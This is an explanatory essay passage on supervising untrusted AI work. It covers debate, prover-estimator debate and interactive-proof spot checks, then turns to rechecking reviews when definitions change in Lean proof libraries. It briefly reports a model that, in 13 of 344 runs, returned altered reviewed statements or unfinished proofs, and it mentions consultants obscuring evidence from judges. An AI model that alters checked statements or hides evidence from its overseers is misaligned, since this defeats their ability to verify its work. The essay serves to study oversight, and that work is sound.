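The number of judgements this method requires grows with the square of $K$, which measures how much small changes in the answers can change the final result. If 1,000 uncertain steps must all be true, $K$ can be about 1,000 and its square a million, so checking every step would take fewer judgements. The method saves work only when $K$ is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps, which here is about 32. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved a version of this theorem in Lean.

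### Estimating instead of pointing

The 2025 paper tries to handle arguments that are too long to write out. In *prover-estimator debate*, the critic no longer has to find the mistake:

1. The worker divides the claim into a few subclaims.
2. The critic estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and how the subclaims depend on one another.
3. The worker picks one subclaim and says whether the critic's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
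4. The worker divides that subclaim in turn. After the last division, a person judges whether the remaining statement is true.

The worker earns a reward by showing that the critic's probabilities are wrong, either because they contradict the critic's earlier ones or because they don't match the person's judgement. The reward depends on the size of the error.

Suppose the worker divides the bridge argument into ten parts, each part into ten smaller ones, and each of those into ten steps. The critic estimates that exactly one of the ten parts is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each part is 90% likely to be true. By the same reasoning, each smaller part is 99% likely to be true and each step 99.9%. These estimates are consistent and imply that the conclusion is false. If the worker chooses a step and the judge finds it true, the critic was wrong by only 0.1 percentage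 points, so the worker earns almost nothing and the critic defeats the argument without finding the mistake.

However, a critic can use the same probabilities against an honest worker whose 1,000 steps are all true. To exclude such cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require honest arguments to be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, then

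$$\Pr[\text{conclusion wrong}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon,$$

and the argument is more stable the smaller $\rho$ is.

One of their examples is the claim that most studies of a drug show that it works. Suppose 200 out of 300 studies are favourable. The claim fails only if at least 50 of those 200 are wrong. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, two will be wrong on average, so the chance that 50 or more are wrong is at most $2/50 = 4\%$. This bound holds even if the errors are correlated. In this example, $\rho$ is 4.

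If the bridge argument is a single list of 1,000 steps, each with a 0.1% chance of being false, one step will be false on average. Exactly one step could be false every time, in which case the conclusion is always wrong and $\rho$ is 1,000.

Dividing the argument into three levels of ten doesn't remove the difficulty. If a claim fails when at least $k$ of its ten subclaims fail, then $\rho$ is $10/k$ at each level. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that the number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows in proportion to $\rho$ raised to the number of levels, which here is $\rho^3$.

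| Subclaims out of ten that must fail | $\rho$ at each level | Debates needed, roughly | Steps out of 1,000 that must be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 125 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 125 |

The bridge argument is in the first row, where the method needs about as many debates as there are steps. The last row needs only eight debates, but there the conclusion can be false only if at least 125 of the 1,000 steps are false, so random checks would also find a false step about once in eight tries. In this example, the method's advantage is that the judge doesn't have to know whether an argument is fragile. Random checks would nearly always pass a fragile false argument. Prover-estimator debate rejects it, but it also rejects fragile true ones.

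The paper proves that a critic can beat dishonest workers on average even when their arguments are unstable. Honest workers are guaranteed to win only if their arguments are stable and they know the answer to every subclaim. A long mathematical proof is unstable because one false step can ruin it, so the paper suggests requiring Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and using debate for the rest.

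It may also be hard to train the critic. The proof that a good enough critic exists uses a procedure that requires the right answers, so nobody can run it in practice. The bound on the critic's computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is about a billion when $q$ is ten.

The original proof defined stability in a way that made the main theorem fail. Three researchers who joined as co-authors found the error and repaired it in the July 2026 version.

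### Questioning one worker

Debate needs a critic about as capable as the worker, and at least one of them must be truthful. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) say these assumptions may be unrealistic and ask what a supervisor can learn from one untrusted worker. They build on *interactive proofs*, in which a powerful *prover* tries to convince a much weaker *verifier* by answering questions. The verifier must accept true claims and reject false ones with high probability, whatever the prover does.

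Freivalds's method shows how strong such questions can be. A worker claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, $A$ and $B$, gives a third table, $C$. The supervisor tosses a coin for each column of $C$, adds up the columns whose coins land heads, and calculates the same sum directly from $A$ and $B$, which takes much less work than multiplying them. If one entry of $C$ is wrong, the sums differ whenever its column is included, which happens half the time. Ten such checks all miss the error less than once in a thousand times.

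This works because the supervisor knows the exact rule for multiplying tables. No such rule exists when the steps depend on human judgement. Chen and colleagues prove that spot checks can still be enough in those cases if a small share of wrong judgements wouldn't change the result. If the result would stay the same with 1% of the judgements wrong, the supervisor has to check on the order of a hundred, even if there are millions. The worker first sends a checksum of all the answers, so that it can't change them after learning which ones the supervisor will check.

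They also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method of this kind works for every task. If the result depends on every judgement being right, as in the bridge argument, the supervisor may have to check them all. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest making such work more robust, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

In these theorems the verifier never makes a mistake when carrying out a check. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, published in September, drop this assumption. A person questions a model about a claim and rejects the claim as soon as one check fails. Let $q$ be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and $c$ the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. Each pass multiplies the evidence, which starts at 1, by

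$$\frac{1}{1 - c(1-q)}.$$

By another theorem, if the person accepts the claim only when the evidence reaches 20, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most 1 in 20, whatever the model does.

For Freivalds' check, $q$ is one half, and a person who performs 95% of checks correctly needs five passes. Even if the model always answers well, the theorem then guarantees only a 77% chance ($0.95^5$) that a true claim is accepted, because the person could make a mistake on any pass.

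The paper's main example is a conference schedule, which has no conflicts if it meets every requirement on a list. The organiser picks a requirement at random and asks the model for the relevant entries. If the list has 1,000 requirements and the schedule breaks one, each check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the conflict. The organiser would need about 3,150 checks to be reasonably sure of finding it, more than three times as many as checking each requirement once, and would almost certainly make a mistake while doing them.

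A task therefore suits this method if one error would affect many of the possible checks. Zhang and colleagues also prove that several small checks can sometimes meet a standard that one large check can't meet with the same effort, because people perform small checks more reliably. They assume, rather than measure, how demanding each check would be.

### Experiments with judges

In the first experiment on debate, Irving and colleagues used a classifier of handwritten digits as the judge. Two programs competed to convince it, and it saw only a few pixels of each image. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The programs couldn't misrepresent a pixel's colour, so the judge could rely on every piece of evidence, which is seldom possible when the evidence consists of statements.

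Later experiments often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. Zhang and colleagues review studies with human and model judges and report that judges are less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' mistakes occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

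Other studies test whether debate favours the truth. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used 145 scenarios, with three turns for each debater and a model as judge. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, which helps the judge only when those beliefs are true.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) found that the effect of debate also depends on the judge. The researchers gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 either correct or mistaken beliefs and had them judge two forms of debate. Debate moved the judges further towards what they already believed. The accuracy of the well-informed judges rose by 2.0 percentage points in one form and 7.6 in the other, while that of the misinformed judges fell by 5.1 and 9.1. Consultancy moved both groups towards chance, and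 final accuracy did not differ significantly between debate and consultancy. The judges became less confident in every condition, even when their accuracy improved. Human judges corrected their mistakes through debate, so experiments with model judges may not predict how well debate works for people.

In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, one model questioned another about difficult exam questions. The answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models. In two other tests, the questioner rejected most of the wrong answers that the other model had been told to defend. No people took part, so the simulations can't show how reliably a person would do the checks.

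## Rechecking when a part changes

After accepting a large piece of work, a supervisor has to decide what to recheck whenever somebody edits it. Rechecking everything would take as much work as the first check, while rechecking only the edited piece can miss faults elsewhere. She can use the dependency graph to decide which pieces to recheck.

### Ten pieces and three edits

Suppose a parcel company promises delivery within three working days and refunds the postage on late parcels. Its software has ten pieces:

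| Piece | Specification | Relies on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Working day | Monday to Friday, except public holidays | – |
| 2. Promised date | The third working day after the order | 1 |
| 3. Late test | Whether a parcel arrived after its promised date | 2 |
| 4. Postage | The postage for a parcel, in euros | – |
| 5. Refund | The postage if the parcel was late, otherwise zero | 3, 4 |
| 6. Refund total | The sum of a month's refunds | 5 |
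| 7. Late share | The share of a month's parcels that were late | 3 |
| 8. Customer email | A message giving the promised date | 2 |
| 9. Driver rota | Two drivers for every working day | 1 |
| 10. Monthly report | The refund total and the late share | 6, 7 |

If a programmer makes Postage faster without changing its results, only piece 4 needs rechecking, because the check on Refund relied only on the specification of Postage.

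If Postage starts returning cents instead of euros, its specification has changed, and everything that relies on it may be wrong. The supervisor rechecks Postage and then Refund. If Refund converts the cents back to euros, it still meets its own specification and she can stop there. If Refund switches to cents too, she must also recheck the refund total and perhaps the monthly report.

Suppose the company begins Saturday deliveries, and somebody changes Working day to "Monday to Saturday". Nobody edits the other nine pieces, and everything still compiles. The tests also pass if they use piece 1 to calculate the expected dates. But a parcel ordered on a Thursday is now due on Monday instead of Tuesday, so the company owes a refund if it arrives on Tuesday. The rota must also include drivers on Saturdays, which their contracts may not allow.

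This edit changes the meaning of eight other specifications without changing their text. The supervisor can't check only Promised date, because that piece still meets its specification. She has to reread the other eight to check whether they still express what the company wants. A test with real dates, such as an order on Thursday 5 March due on Tuesday 10 March, would have failed and shown the problem.

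### Changed definitions in a proof library

*ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example in Lean. A definition called `clamp` forces a number into a range. With limits of 0 and 100, for example, it turns 130 into 100. It applies the upper limit first and then the lower one. An edit reverses the order, which makes no difference unless the lower limit is above the upper one. If the lower limit is 5 and the upper limit is 0, the old definition turns 7 into 5 and the new one turns it into 0. Every proof in the file still compiles after the edit, but the statements of five theorems depend on `clamp`, two of them only indirectly, through another definition.

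The kernel reports no error in such cases, but another program can flag them. ProofPatch stores each human review with a fingerprint of the statement and of every definition behind it, and returns the review to a person if any of these change. It ignores changes in notation and in proofs. It can't determine whether the new meaning is acceptable.

Che and colleagues tested the tool on 229 edits to files in Mathlib, assuming that someone had already reviewed every theorem in them. Of these 12,898 hypothetical reviews, the tool sent 118 back for rechecking. Comparing only the text of each statement would have sent back 94, more than half of them needlessly, and missed 78 of the 118. The test counts a change as real only if the tool's own method detects it, so it can't show that the tool misses nothing. In practice, 26 of the reviews the tool sent back were false alarms, because the theorems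 still stated the same facts as before.

### Joining two libraries for Moonshine

The Moonshine formalization of November 2026 shows how much rechecking a version change can cause. The Monster is a very large group of symmetries, and the smallest space on which it acts non-trivially has 196,883 dimensions. The number 196,884 appears in the *j*-function, which comes from a different part of mathematics. Mathematicians eventually explained the near match with $V^\natural$, an infinite-dimensional object whose symmetries form the Monster and whose layers have the sizes given by the *j*-function.

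Guu and collaborators wanted to prove this connection in Lean. One library, LeanVOA, already contained $V^\natural$, and another, by the AI company Axiom, contained the Monster. The two used different versions of Lean and Mathlib, so the team first had to move LeanVOA to compatible versions.

Both libraries also contained the Griess algebra, which has 196,884 dimensions and the Monster as its group of symmetries. But they described it with different coordinates, and Lean treated the two versions as unrelated objects. The team had to build a translation $f$ from one to the other and prove that it preserves products and a rule, similar to the dot product, that assigns a number to any two elements:

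$$f(xy) = f(x)f(y), \qquad \langle f(x), f(y)\rangle = \langle x, y\rangle.$$

If $g$ is a symmetry of the first version, then translating from the second version to the first, applying $g$, and translating back gives a symmetry of the second. The team could therefore use results about the Monster from one library in the other.

Guu points out that someone still has to judge whether such a translation matches the objects as intended. For example, sending each complex number $a + bi$ to $a - bi$ preserves every sum and product, and so does leaving each number alone. The kernel accepts both translations, but only the second is right for a user who cares which numbers lie above the real axis.

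Copying definitions from one library into the other doesn't remove the need for a bridge. Popov and Rastelli (2026) explain in *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* that an earlier release of LeanVOA contained word-for-word copies of Axiom's definitions. Lean treats structures declared in two places as different types even if their text is identical, so Axiom's theorem about the Monster would not have applied to the copies. Popov and Rastelli solved this with a separate package that uses Axiom's own structures. In release 1.06, they independently proved the result that Guu's team was working on.

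Guu's proof relies on the team's own copy of LeanVOA, fixed at one version. The kernel has checked the proof against that copy, but the check leaves open who will maintain the copy or follow changes in the original. After a report from an outside reviewer, release 1.1 of the original marked 97 declarations "vacuous — do not cite", because they assume objects of a kind that the library proves cannot exist. None of them is a main result, so this casts no doubt on the Moonshine theorem. But anyone who builds on the team's copy will see these warnings only if somebody adds them to it.

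### Semantic debt

Guu uses the term *semantic debt* for what builds up when later work relies on definitions whose meaning nobody has checked. For example, in the logic textbook that Feng and colleagues formalised, one early lemma relied on 79 declarations. If each had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be $1 - 0.99^{79}$, or about 55%. Every result that uses the lemma carries this risk and may add to it.

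Anyone can recheck a proof by rerunning the kernel, but users can't easily repeat someone else's judgement that a definition is right. They therefore have to trust a library's maintainers, who must judge again whenever the library or something it relies on changes. AI has made it easy to produce proofs but not to make these judgements, so Guu concludes that the bottleneck has shifted from provers to maintainers.

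The argument is plausible, but it rests on one project, and Guu doesn't report how many definitions were wrong or how long it took to review them. It also applies more to libraries than to single theorems such as Fermat's Last Theorem, where people have to read only the final statement and its definitions. Clason, Helin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* that a library has no main result, so somebody has to compare every definition and theorem with its intended meaning.

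Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, expects a similar backlog. He argues that as proofs become abundant, they will accumulate faster than people can verify them, write them up readably, referee them and work them into textbooks. Working a result into textbooks includes restating it in its natural generality and connecting it with related results. Tao considers this stage the most valuable and the one where AI can help least.

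### What agents can maintain

*A Software Infrastructure Proposal for Mathematical Research with AI Agents* (Cosme Llópez, 2026) proposes a network of libraries in which agents do most of the upkeep and keep different versions compatible. The paper also acknowledges that a mistake in a statement that no person has read may go unnoticed and spread to whatever builds on it.

Agents already do this kind of work at Lean Pool, an archive of 211 projects with 3.2 million lines of Lean. Ilin (2026) reports in *Lean Pool* that one upgrade of Lean and Mathlib stopped 100 of 143 projects from compiling, another stopped 97 of 191, and a third affected only 3 of 148. Agents repaired the failures, though the second of these upgrades needed more work after the first round of repairs. AI wrote most of the paper, including the part with these figures, as Ilin states at the start.

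Agents are well suited to such repairs because Lean checks each one immediately, though it doesn't check whether a repaired statement has kept its meaning. Lean Pool has used language models to review statements, but nobody has independently measured how accurate these reviews are, and the archive has since paused the service.

Clason and colleagues found that AI reviewers could disagree widely. They had agents build a library about inverse problems, which involve working out a cause from indirect measurements, as in a medical scan. GPT-5.6 Sol raised about 300 objections to the quality of the code. Claude Opus 5, which had written the code, acted on slightly more than half of them. In a new session, the same model then raised more than 450 objections to the revised code. Reviews of meaning were more consistent. An early review found 17 mismatches among 224 items. After the team had reorganised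 the library and switched to a newer model, three further rounds found one mismatch in total.

*Lean Census* (2026) reports that Tau Ceti, a library that also leaves its reviews to agents, has nearly three times as many lines as Mathlib. But size is a poor measure of how useful a library is to others. *Lean Census* also found that AI-written libraries have longer proofs than human-written ones and state more facts inside those proofs, where other proofs can't reuse them. *EconCSLib* (2026) describes its own AI-written code as bloated and messier than a human project's would be.

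A supervisor can let agents repair proofs while forbidding them to change reviewed statements. Che and colleagues tried this in 344 runs with one model. In 13 of them, the model returned a file with an altered statement or an unfinished proof, and the tool rejected all 13.

This evidence weakens the case that people must do all the maintenance, but they must still make the judgements of meaning that concern Guu. Tools may reduce how many are needed, since ProofPatch returned fewer than 1% of reviews in a test that kept the versions of Lean and Mathlib fixed. But ProofPatch returns every review when either version changes, and the Moonshine project needed such a change.

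### Keeping reviews up to date

A review is useful after an edit only if its record shows which version the reviewer read. Clason and colleagues store fingerprints of the formal statement, the ordinary-language statement and everything these rely on. They also record whether an author or an agent did the reading. The review expires when any fingerprint changes, but remains valid if only the proof changes. This made it practical to reorganise the library several times, because the authors could see which statements needed another reading.

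The source can change as well as the code. Shum (2026), in *From Lecture Notes to Lean*, describes a project to formalise his own probability textbook. Before accepting a reviewed piece, the workflow confirms that the textbook passage, the Lean statement, the supporting lemmas and the relevant parts of Mathlib are still current. If any of them has changed, someone has to repeat the review. In one case, an agent found a counterexample to a theorem about splitting an integral into two parts, because the book had left out an assumption. Correcting such a passage means earlier reviews of it are out of date, even if the Lean code stays the same. The project also keeps failed attempts, so that later workers can see why a formulation didn't work.

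A program can work out which reviews to reopen. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (Pegden, 2026) describes Trellis, a system that does this whenever an agent edits a statement. Agents can't change a statement that a person has approved unless the person approves it again.

Work that has already passed a check also needs rechecking when the check becomes stricter. Clason and colleagues required each theorem to have an example that satisfied its assumptions. A standard theorem about when a method converges passed with a trivial example, an operator that turns everything into zero. When they later ruled out trivial examples, this was the only theorem without an acceptable example. Its assumptions were so strict that many ordinary methods could never satisfy them. The team removed the theorem and published a correction listing the arguments in Clason's lecture notes that had wrongly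 relied on it. The conclusions of those arguments are still true.

Every correction should come with such a list, and the dependency graph can be used to draft it. If the parcel company finds a mistake in Late test, it should warn whoever uses the refunds, the refund total, the late share or the monthly report. People who use only the customer email or the rota don't need the warning.

Someone also has to be responsible for each part. Guu wants maintainers who can explain what a change means and take responsibility for the versions they support. Tao proposes that authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result should not publish it, even if a program has verified the proof. This takes time. Agents have reviewed all of the roughly 200 items in Clason and colleagues' library, but the authors have read only 22 of its 51 definitions and 25 of its 73 theorems. Recording who has read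 each part at least shows users which parts no person has vouched for.

### Upgrading or staying on an old version

New versions of Lean and Mathlib come out so often, and rename or move so much, that many projects pin the exact versions they use. *Lean Refactor* (2026) adds that AI models can't be relied on to know the latest names, because their training ended before the newest releases.

Staying on an old version saves work at first, but the project doesn't receive corrections. A project that stayed on Lean 4.32.1, for example, would still have the kernel that accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The project also becomes harder to combine with newer libraries, and upgrading it later takes more work.

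Upgrading may require repairs, new bridges and another reading of the statements. If a project has 500 reviewed statements and each takes fifteen minutes to reread, a full review takes 125 hours. Reviewing them all for monthly upgrades would take 1,500 hours a year. Upgrading once a year would take only 125, but a correction could arrive almost a year late.

A supervisor could have agents test each new release on a separate copy of the project and report what breaks, while people reread the statements once or twice a year. She should upgrade sooner if a published correction affects something the project relies on.
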